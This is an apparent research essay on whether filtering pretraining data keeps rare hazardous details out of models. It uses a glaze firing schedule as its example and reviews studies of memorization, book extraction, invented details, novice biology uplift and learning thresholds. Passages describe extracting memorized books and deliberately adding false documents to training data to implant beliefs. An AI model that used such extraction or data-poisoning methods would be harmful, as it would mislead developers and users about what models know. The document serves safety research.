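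| Attempts | Passage with a 1% chance | Passage with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Each attempt has to start from the passage's own opening words, which people asking for an article seldom supply. Suppose a model writes 10,000 articles on crystalline glazes, and one in 100 happens to include the words that introduce the schedule. The model then has 100 attempts at the schedule, and if each has a 1% chance of reproducing it, the schedule will probably appear in at least one article. If only one article in the 10,000 includes those words, the chance is 1%.

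### How much of a book a model can repeat

The most detailed measurements come from copyright research. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They repeated the 100-token test every ten characters through each book and measured how much of the text lay in continuations to which the model assigned a probability above a chosen threshold.

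Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could repeat only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table gives the share of each of two novels that each model would continue correctly with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | First Harry Potter book | *Sandman Slim* |
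|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost the whole Harry Potter book by giving it the first few words of the first chapter and then feeding it its own output. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, at points where the model would otherwise have stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported that deployed commercial models can also reproduce text from copyrighted books.

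Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4% and 6%. Longer prompts also draw out more of a book. Llama 3.1 70B could repeat about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800.

One of the team's checks happens to resemble a hazard filter. Microsoft didn't train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, so the model should not be able to repeat Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could repeat only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama. Leaving out the book had kept Coates's own prose out of the model, but not the passages that many other pages quote. In the same way, a developer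 who removed the potters' pages would keep the schedule out of a model only if few other pages had copied it.

### Near copies, improbable copies and short ones

A model can reproduce a passage with only a comma missing and still fail a test for exact copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, March 2026) measures how often models produce such near-copies, allowing up to five token changes in each 50-token continuation. Estimating the probability of a near-copy reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper instead searches among the model's most likely continuations, which takes about as much computation as 20 attempts and never overstates the probability.

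OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, could repeat 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly and at least 2.57% with small changes. A test of Llama 2 70B found 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that the model could reproduce only with changes. About 80% of them had no chance of appearing exactly under the sampling settings used. The changes were typically to spelling, punctuation and spacing.

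Such changes don't matter in a novel, but five tokens are enough to change both temperatures in a firing schedule. A test for exact matches would miss a correct schedule with different punctuation, and a test that allows changes would count a schedule with the wrong temperatures as a match. For technical text, checking the figures separately from the wording would make more sense.

Some memorized text is also too improbable for a model ever to produce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for books in its training data with those for newer books by the same authors. It counted 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized because the model gave those passages higher probabilities than anything in the author's newer book. But only 12.3% of the novel would be nearly certain to appear word for word within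 100,000 attempts. The other memorized passages are evidence of what the model has stored, but most of them would probably never appear on a web page.

The same paper found that short matches are poor evidence of memorization. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia passages by ten tokens, it matched 7.5% of those in its training data. For comparable passages written after its training ended, the rate was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable wording. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

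An instruction to hold the kiln at 1,080 °C for three hours is only a dozen or so tokens long. A model could give it correctly without being able to repeat any 50-token passage from the potters' page, so low scores on these tests don't show that generated text lacks short technical details.

### Copies in the training data

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes early findings on how model size and repetition affect memorization. In 2021, researchers reported that memorization rises by a roughly constant amount each time a model's size doubles. In 2022, others found that it rises more than proportionally with the number of copies of a text in the training data, and that models seldom memorize text with few copies.

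Newer work mostly confirms this. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in the field, and adds that larger models need fewer copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters memorized less than one with 3 billion. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that memorization rises with both the number of copies and model size. It also found that models memorized more complex passages less often when there were at most ten copies, but that complexity made almost no difference with hundreds of copies. If a schedule full of unusual figures counts as complex text, models would be less likely to memorize one with only a few copies, both because it is rarely repeated and because it is complex.

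Models do not always memorize passages that are repeated in their training data. *Don't Forget!* (2026), a study of when memorization happens during training, assembled a comparison group of passages that each occurred more than five times in the training data but that the finished models could not repeat. Models also sometimes memorize rare passages. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) has a separate category, recollection, for memorized text with five copies or fewer. Its examples of more common text include a Bible passage with 175 copies. The number of copies needed also depends on how much other text is in the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) and the *Hubble* (2025) models indicate that a larger body of text dilutes each item.

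The clearest departure from earlier findings is in *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times each. Neither model could repeat them, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. The developers credit a modified training method that skips some tokens when adjusting the model, so the model never learns an unbroken sequence. This method could greatly reduce exact copying if other developers adopted it, but models might still learn the facts in a passage.

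Most models can reproduce a passage word for word if it appears on hundreds of pages, but tail loss was never likely to remove such a common passage. A model will probably not memorize a page that contains the only copy of a rare detail. Verbatim memorization therefore weakens the reassurance only for hazardous specifics that people have copied widely, and nobody has published a count of those.

Rare details are also easiest to catch when a model copies them word for word. Even if a classifier let the kiln article through, a simple search for sentences from the potters' page would find the copied schedule. This works only if the developer has kept the original page, and a search for exact matches could miss a passage with a few changed words.

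### Technical text with many copies

Computer code is the best-studied technical text, and much of what models repeat from it is boilerplate. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that software licences were by far the most common kind of memorized snippet in code models. The models had also memorized documentation and some unique snippets. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a general model completed many training documents word for word, especially licences.

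In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) selected functions (self-contained pieces of a program) with substantial logic of their own, such as business rules, rather than boilerplate. They gave each model the function's first line and the code before it, then ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs. To rule out functions that any good model would write, they counted only those that an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that code, had failed to reproduce.

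The models reproduced 0.3–1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. They reproduced another 0.3–3.4% in different wording that did the same thing on at least 80% of the inputs. Comparing text alone would have missed more than 90% of the functions the researchers found by running the code. This kind of memorization was more common where the training data contained many similar versions of a function. Code is perhaps the closest thing to a written procedure that researchers can test automatically, and these results suggest that searches for exact copies could miss much of what a model passes on.

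In medicine, how often models repeat text word for word depends heavily on the type of document. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Meditron, a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained further on medical text. The table shows how often each model repeated at least 30 tokens in a row after a 50-token prompt.

| Model | Clinical guidelines | Research abstracts | Full research articles |
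|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Meditron 7B | 10.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Meditron 70B | 21.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The extra training made the models much better at repeating guidelines but hardly any better at repeating research papers. Repeated text in the guidelines probably explains part of this difference. Of the 400 longer matches from the guidelines that the researchers read, 192 were the same website disclaimer. Across guidelines and papers, 118 matches contained drug information, such as instructions for taking a medicine. Most copied text came within the first 100 tokens after the prompt, so the models tended to depart from the source soon afterwards.

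Models also copy little when they write research papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. The generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, even though some of the originals were probably in the training data. One of the few exceptions was a table of dataset statistics that many papers had reported. This suggests that models can reproduce specific figures exactly if enough authors repeat them.

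Laws are perhaps the closest parallel to engineering standards, because people reproduce the official wording rather than paraphrase it. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 32 models could recite 200 often-cited German legal provisions from memory. Models that recited the provisions better also tended to write better answers to legal exam questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the provisions used in the exams. Giving seven of the models the relevant laws raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Accurate recall may simply be a sign of wider legal knowledge, and the researchers don't claim that it causes better answers. They also cite an earlier study in which models struggled to reproduce Chinese laws faithfully, so official status doesn't guarantee accurate recall.

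No published study seems to measure how often models repeat laboratory protocols, service manuals or engineering standards. The closest evidence comes from Cooper's group, which included a few manuals and cookbooks among the 200 books it tested, but it measured whole books rather than the instructions in them. One can only guess which procedures are copied often enough for models to memorize them. Manuals for popular products are good candidates, because many sites host the same file. Standards are less certain, because publishers sell many of them and few sites can post the full text. Textbook methods appear in many books, but each author words them differently, so a model may learn a method thoroughly without memorizing anyone's description of it.

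### What models repeat in ordinary use

Giving a model half of a passage tests what it can repeat, but what reaches the web depends on what it repeats when people ask for letters, articles and tutorials. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 such requests to chatbots from four companies. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters with the chatbots' answers.

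Between 7% and 15% of each model's text lay in such stretches. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Many of the matches were stock phrases, since 50 characters is only eight or nine words. But news articles about events from before a model's training ended contained almost twice as much matching text as articles about later events, so memorization accounts for a good part of it. Human writing matched the web much less. In each of the three kinds of writing compared, at least half of the human texts contained no match, although some film reviewers had plainly copied older reviews.

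Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a matching stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At the lower rate, ten billion generated pages would include a million with a 1,000-character match. Most of the longest matches were code, such as 1,024 characters in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Telling the models not to copy reduced copying on average, but they still occasionally repeated passages of 600 or 700 characters.

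Aerni and colleagues found that sampling temperature had a negligible effect on copying, although lowering it usually makes rare wording less common. If a model gives every token of a memorized passage a high probability, sampling methods that favour likely tokens are unlikely to remove the passage.

Those chatbots are now old, and the researchers had to use web text as a stand-in for the companies' secret training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did not need a stand-in because they used three models with public training data, which they could search in full. The models had 7 or 32 billion parameters and no chatbot training, and they continued whatever text they received.

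| What the model received | Outputs with at least 50 copied tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling its training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

With no prompt, the models mostly produced licences, code, templates and other text with many copies. Across the kinds of prompt, the copied stretches typically had 10 to 149 copies in the smaller models' English training data, but some had only one. When Barmina and colleagues counted only the stretches with a single copy, 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained at least 50 copied tokens. Some of this text may have had near copies that an exact search would miss, but a single exact copy in the training data is sometimes enough for a model to reproduce a passage unprompted.

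Unprompted output is not much like what people post online, and training a model as a chatbot could make copying either more or less common. The prompts that resembled sentences in the training data led to far less copying than the openings of real documents did, and they are closer to a request for an article on ceramics. Barmina and colleagues didn't test prompts that name a document's topic, title or author without quoting it, such as a request for an article on one particular glaze.

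## Procedures with invented details that may still work

An unfiltered model that retains only part of the potters' page may still write a complete firing schedule. It usually fills in missing temperatures with plausible ones, so the schedule looks just like a correct one. If the invented figures ruin the firing, it hardly matters how often such schedules appear online. Whether they ruin it depends on which details are wrong and by how much. The reader also matters, because an error that ruins a potter's firing may not stop a later model from learning the correct figure.

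### Why models fill the gaps

The probabilities a model gives to all possible texts must add up to 1, so if it gives rare sentences too little, it must give other text too much. LeBrun and colleagues looked for this excess by making 30 random edits in a row to each of 500,000 sentences from their artificial language. They swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens, and compared the model's probability with the true one as the edits accumulated. When an unedited sentence and a heavily edited one were equally rare in the language, the model underestimated the probability of the unedited one and overestimated that of the edited one.

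The rare text that a model produces therefore differs from the rare text it learned from. But the experiment only partly explains the convincing errors of current models. A sentence with 30 random edits is mostly gibberish, unlike a schedule with one wrong temperature, which is still fluent. The experiment also used small models from the GPT-2 family.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes fluent errors by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any model can do the second task, if imperfectly, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability. The paper proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in this sorting task. Some facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays or the firing temperatures of unusual glazes. If such a fact wasn't in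 a model's training data, the model can't sort the true version from the false ones, so it will also make mistakes when it writes.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many the model has never seen. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that occur only once in it, about 20% of further observations will be of things not yet seen. A model that writes about glazes in the same proportions as its training text will therefore come to an unfamiliar one about a fifth of the time, and then it has to guess. Kalai and colleagues put the minimum error rate at

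*s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

where *N* is the number of training statements, *s* is the share of them whose subject appears only once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Suppose *s* is 20%, each glaze has 100 possible wrong temperatures and *δ* is zero. With a million statements, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 6%. With 100 million, it guarantees about 16.5%.

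More training text might not help much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the result, notes that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the dataset grows.

The formula applies to models straight after pretraining, and a model could escape it by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this because most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because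 a mistake loses nine points.

If developers adopted that remedy, models would leave more gaps and invent fewer details. This would be better for almost everyone, but it would slightly weaken the protection that errors give. A potter who sees a gap in a firing schedule knows to look elsewhere for the temperature, instead of wasting a firing on an invented one.

### Eight details in one procedure

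The full procedure for the glaze might have eight details that matter: the proportion of zinc oxide in the recipe, the thickness of the coat, the heating rate, the top temperature, the ten-minute hold, the cooling rate, the second temperature and the three-hour hold. If a model gets each detail right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a fraction *p⁸* of its texts will have all eight right.

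| Chance that each detail is right | All eight right | No more than one wrong | Two critical details right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |
| 90% | 43% | 81% | 81% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.7% | 98% |

When accuracy per detail rises from 50% to 90%, fully correct procedures become 110 times as common. Errors could therefore make one generation of models nearly useless as a source for the glaze but hardly reduce the usefulness of the next generation.

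But details from the same page are unlikely to be independent. If a model reproduced every detail correctly in half of its texts and none in the rest, 50% of its texts would be fully correct, rather than 0.4%. The true figure is probably between the two.

The requirement that every detail be right is also too strict. Some details have wide tolerances, and the heating rate may hardly matter for a small pot. Other errors are easy to see and correct. If the coat is too thick, the glaze runs down the side of the pot, and the potter applies less next time. The last column of the table assumes that only the second temperature and the long hold have to be right from the start. If either is wrong, no crystals form, and the error is hard to identify because that result has many possible causes. If each detail is right half the time, the procedure then works in a quarter of the texts.

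Wrong values may also be close to the right ones, as many of GPT-4.1's mistakes were in the GPTKB project. Holding for two and a half hours might still grow crystals, although using a closely related ingredient might not.

However, the critical details may well be the ones that models most often get wrong. Six of the eight details might be much the same for most stoneware glazes, and a model might get each of those right 99% of the time. It might get each of the two critical details, which are unusual, right only 10% of the time. On average, 77% of its details would be correct, but both critical details would be right in only 1% of its texts, so almost every schedule would fail. Neither a high nor a low average accuracy therefore shows whether a procedure works.

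### Errors in ordinary laboratory protocols

No one has published error rates for model-written firing schedules, but researchers have measured errors in routine laboratory protocols. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) examined 100 attempts by ten AI systems to reconstruct ten common genetic sequencing protocols. Eighty-eight attempts left out information the systems could have recovered, and 77 added something unsupported. Twenty-four included a wrong operation or applied an operation to the wrong target. All 100 described the workflow differently from the reference version.

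Those rates are high for common protocols, and results on obscure ones would probably be worse. But the checks counted any departure from a reference version, even one that might make no difference in the lab, and a single mistake could count in several categories. Some departures might also be improvements. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test of whether models could improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, which was chosen partly because its simplicity leaves room for improvement.

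Published protocols often need changes before they work. According to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, scientists get a new technique to work by repeated trial and error, adjusting it for their instruments and substituting materials they already have. Someone who can adapt a correct protocol this way can probably also fix some errors in an incorrect one, but a beginner may not be able to do either.

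Models are still fairly poor at making such changes. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments and asked nine models to make them. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts fell well short of full marks. Making a change is harder than recalling separate figures because the change has to fit the steps before and after it.

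But models are getting better at finding mistakes. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported that every model tested was worse than a strong expert at working out what had gone wrong in unpublished procedures. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model did better than such an expert. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that classifies and repairs errors in written protocols, including errors planted by the researchers and errors that occurred naturally. The system did better than language models working alone, although other language models did most of the grading.

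Automatic repair matters for text that is already online, because somebody in 2027 can use a much better model to check a model-written page from 2025 for mistakes. The newer model may correct an impossible cooling rate using general facts about kilns. It is less likely to detect that an ordinary-looking schedule lacks an unusual three-hour hold.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on what happens when people follow models' advice comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the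 usual safeguards turned off. Neither group received any protocols.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

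The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

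Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People with access to models found them less helpful as the trial went on, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from even accurate text.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to separate bad advice from lack of skill. They looked at one task that required people to choose materials and a method before any manual work. Sixty people in the group with models had requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

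The notebooks were evidence against that explanation, because many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate was therefore 12 of the 29 people who could have succeeded (41%), rather than 12 of 56 (21%). Nobody knows how many of the others would have failed later anyway.

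This is fairly direct evidence that models' errors can stop beginners, at least when the errors concern a choice that everything else depends on. But this protection may already have weakened. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models, so the effect on beginners' success in the laboratory is unknown.

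Results are very different for tasks that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of such tasks. The beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were missing some of the correct information the models could have given them.

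These trials are an imperfect guide to what people could do with model-written text. All the participants could ask follow-up questions. Somebody who finds an invented schedule on a web page can't do that there, although they can ask a chatbot why the crystals didn't form. The participants were also complete beginners, while an experienced potter would spot many errors at once.

### What a model learns from conflicting text

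A model in training never fires a kiln, so it gets no sign that a firing schedule has failed. But it may read hundreds of versions of the schedule, and mistakes that would ruin a single version can partly cancel out across them.

Suppose 30% of the texts about the glaze give the correct three-hour hold, and the other 70% are divided evenly among 35 wrong times. Each wrong time appears in only 2% of the texts, so the correct one is 15 times as common as any of them. A model that copied these frequencies would give three hours as its most likely answer. If the other 70% all left out the hold, as most stoneware schedules do, the model's most likely answer would leave it out too.

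Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers beyond this effect of numbers. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each worked once correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copied frequencies would score exactly 50%, however many forms the errors took.

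With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. Smaller models showed no such preference on the main problems. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the models did not filter them out at all. The correct solution then got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. It fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable.

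Tests on models with up to about 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and about 50% for consistent ones. The preference for correct answers is small and did not grow with model size. The models did somewhat favor the correct answer over one type of consistent error, which changed only the first step of a calculation. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

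The results when errors outnumbered correct answers may matter more for carriers. With four random errors for every correct solution, models still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, more than the 20% they would have given it by copying frequencies. When the errors all followed the same false rule, models preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons if 60% of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90% if 80% did.

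Krestnikov worked alone, on artificial mathematics and with models far smaller than commercial ones, and has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version of the paper after better measurements contradicted them. The result for random errors also applies less well to the glaze, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from other problems but can't learn from general ceramics that this glaze needs three hours. For arbitrary figures like that, the simple effect of numbers is probably more important.

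Because of that effect, the low figure from the eight-detail calculation describes only the risk from relying on a single text. If each detail is right in half of the texts and the errors are scattered, only about one text in 256 (0.4%) is fully correct, but the correct value of each detail is still the most common one. A later model could therefore learn the whole procedure from texts that nearly all contain mistakes, and so could a person who compared a few dozen versions.

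### An attempt to teach false biology

If errors in text reliably kept knowledge out of a model, developers could add them on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the biology documents from which they had drawn their word list. One version had changes that a non-expert would not notice. The other was drastically altered and full of references to school-level cell biology. They then added the false documents to the data for the last phase of pretraining.

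The false documents seemed to slow the models' learning of the real material slightly in later training, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The filtered models often scored higher on the proxy test after training on the false documents.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models scored higher because the rewritten documents made them familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test, such as correct answers that stand out by their length or wording. If so, the higher scores don't mean that the models had regained the removed knowledge. The models may also have learned from true statements that survived the rewriting, since a document with a few false details can still be mostly accurate.

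They offer another explanation for the failure, which fits Krestnikov's results. Claude rewrote each document separately, so the falsehoods were probably inconsistent across documents, and the models had no coherent false account to learn. An earlier small-scale experiment at Anthropic had implanted false beliefs successfully. To make a filtered model believe something false about the glaze, a developer would presumably do better to repeat one wrong temperature in every document than to invent a new one each time.

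### Shared mistakes and scattered ones

Unfiltered models may make the same mistakes without coordinating. Models from many companies nearly always produce "oak" when asked to name a tree, and they may likewise all give an ordinary stoneware schedule when asked how to fire a glaze they have learned little about. Invented details protect best when models share them like this, because the wrong value would mislead a potter who compared several pages, and a later model would learn it as the normal answer.

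Tail loss is also greatest in this situation, because the ordinary value has replaced the rare one almost everywhere. The two protections therefore overlap, so multiplying them as if they were independent would be wrong. Invented details add the most protection when the schedule appears on many pages because somebody asks for the glaze by name, but the models have never learned the critical figures.

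Once models can reproduce a detail fairly accurately, their errors largely stop offering protection. The errors will tend to scatter around the right value, so some fall within the tolerance and the rest cancel out across many texts. A filtered model could then learn the detail even if most pages get it wrong.

Researchers could find out which kind of error is more common without studying a hazardous subject. They could ask a range of models for the firing schedules of a few hundred obscure glazes, compare the answers with the potters' own pages, and count how often the wrong answers match each other. Potters could then test a sample of the incorrect schedules to see how many work anyway.

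## How much text a filtered model needs before it learns

A filtered model may not learn the glaze schedule even if correct copies reach its training data, because there may be too few copies or too much other text between them. The number of copies needed depends on the size of the model and the amount of other training data, and could be anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands.

### A threshold for learning

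In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth city and an employer, and its wording varied each time it appeared. The researchers then had the models complete statements about these people.

With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero for models up to a certain size, then rose quickly above 60% for larger ones. The share of biographies in the training text had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and it improved steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model was trained on each one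 about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model's parameters can hold only so much information, and training tends to fill them with whatever most reduces the average prediction error. Storing a little more about a fact reduces that error in proportion to the fact's frequency in the training text. The same capacity could instead hold general patterns from web text, but each extra pattern helps less than the one before. If *M* is the model's capacity and *α* describes how quickly its error on web text falls as *M* grows, a fact is worth storing only above a frequency proportional to

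*1/M^(α + 1)*

A larger model has capacity left for rarer facts after learning the most useful general patterns. Accuracy jumped in the experiment because all the biographies were equally common, so they crossed the threshold together.

In a further test with biographies of varying frequency, the exponent was 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 the theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Three families of open models showed the same general trend on questions about Wikipedia subjects, with page views as a stand-in for frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a comparable threshold for the skill of comparing things. The versions of one open model with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to do it correctly, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did.

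Learning looks much smoother in commercial models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy rose gradually with model size and with the number of publications on the topic. These two factors explained 60% of the variation.

The two results are compatible. If each fact has its own threshold, the average over many facts that differ in frequency and difficulty will rise gradually. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in mixed data for this reason. For a single schedule, a modest increase in the number of copies could still take a model from having learned none of it to having learned it well.

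### The same copies in a larger body of text

Gu and colleagues' threshold is a share of the training text rather than a number of copies. The best evidence that shares matter comes from *Hubble*, a set of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted between 1 and 256 copies of each book passage, biography and test question at random points in the web text. The same 79.9 million inserted tokens made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all the tests, the models trained on the larger set needed more copies to memorize a text equally well.

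Suppose 16 copies of the glaze schedule in 100 billion tokens are just enough for a model to learn it, or one copy per 6.25 billion tokens. Keeping that rate would take 80 copies in 500 billion tokens and 2,400 in 15 trillion, the amount of text Meta used to train Llama 3.

More model-written text therefore doesn't by itself make the schedule easier to learn. If the number of generated pages and the size of the training data both double, the number of copies of the schedule also doubles, but their share of the data stays the same. That share rises only if a larger fraction of pages include the schedule, and tail loss reduces that fraction.

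Comparing facts by their share of the training text also resolves an apparent contradiction between experiments. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 fictional people into web text, for a billion tokens in all. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but its recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100. Gu and colleagues' model had failed after 3,000 appearances. Lu and Zhang's biographies averaged about 63 tokens, so ten copies made up one part in 1.6 million of the training text. In the run that failed, 320,000 people shared a fifth of the text, so each person also had one part in 1.6 million.

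Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model began to learn steadily at about one part in a million. We can use that threshold and the exponent of 1.152 to estimate how many copies of a 100-token passage larger models would need.

| Model size (parameters) | Copies needed in 1.5 trillion tokens | Copies needed in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 700 million | 1,060 | 10,600 |
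| 7 billion | 74 | 740 |
| 70 billion | 5 | 52 |

These figures are very rough because they extrapolate a rule from small models over a thousandfold range. The figures for the largest model are probably too low, because the theory assumes that training lasts long enough for the model to learn everything worth storing, and it sets no minimum number of exposures. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, still missed about three quarters of the trivia questions that had ten matching documents.

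The estimates help show when tail loss would matter. In the earlier example with the pottery supplier, 60 copies of the schedule got past the filter with a tenfold tail loss, and 510 would have got past without it. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, that difference would affect whether a model learns the schedule only if the model has between about 10 and 60 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would not learn it even from 510 copies, while one with 70 billion would learn it from 60.

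### How slowly filtered models relearn

Researchers have also measured how much concentrated training on a removed subject a filtered model needs to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, or two passes through the documents behind their word list. The filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one on the proxy questions. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

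In a modern training set of 15 trillion tokens, 305 million is only about 0.002%. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 8.4% of documents. In a training set this size, a filter that missed one in 4,000 of those documents would let through about 305 million tokens, assuming they were of average length. But in pretraining, each page of this text would be mixed with about 49,000 pages on other subjects, so it would probably affect the model much less than in concentrated training.

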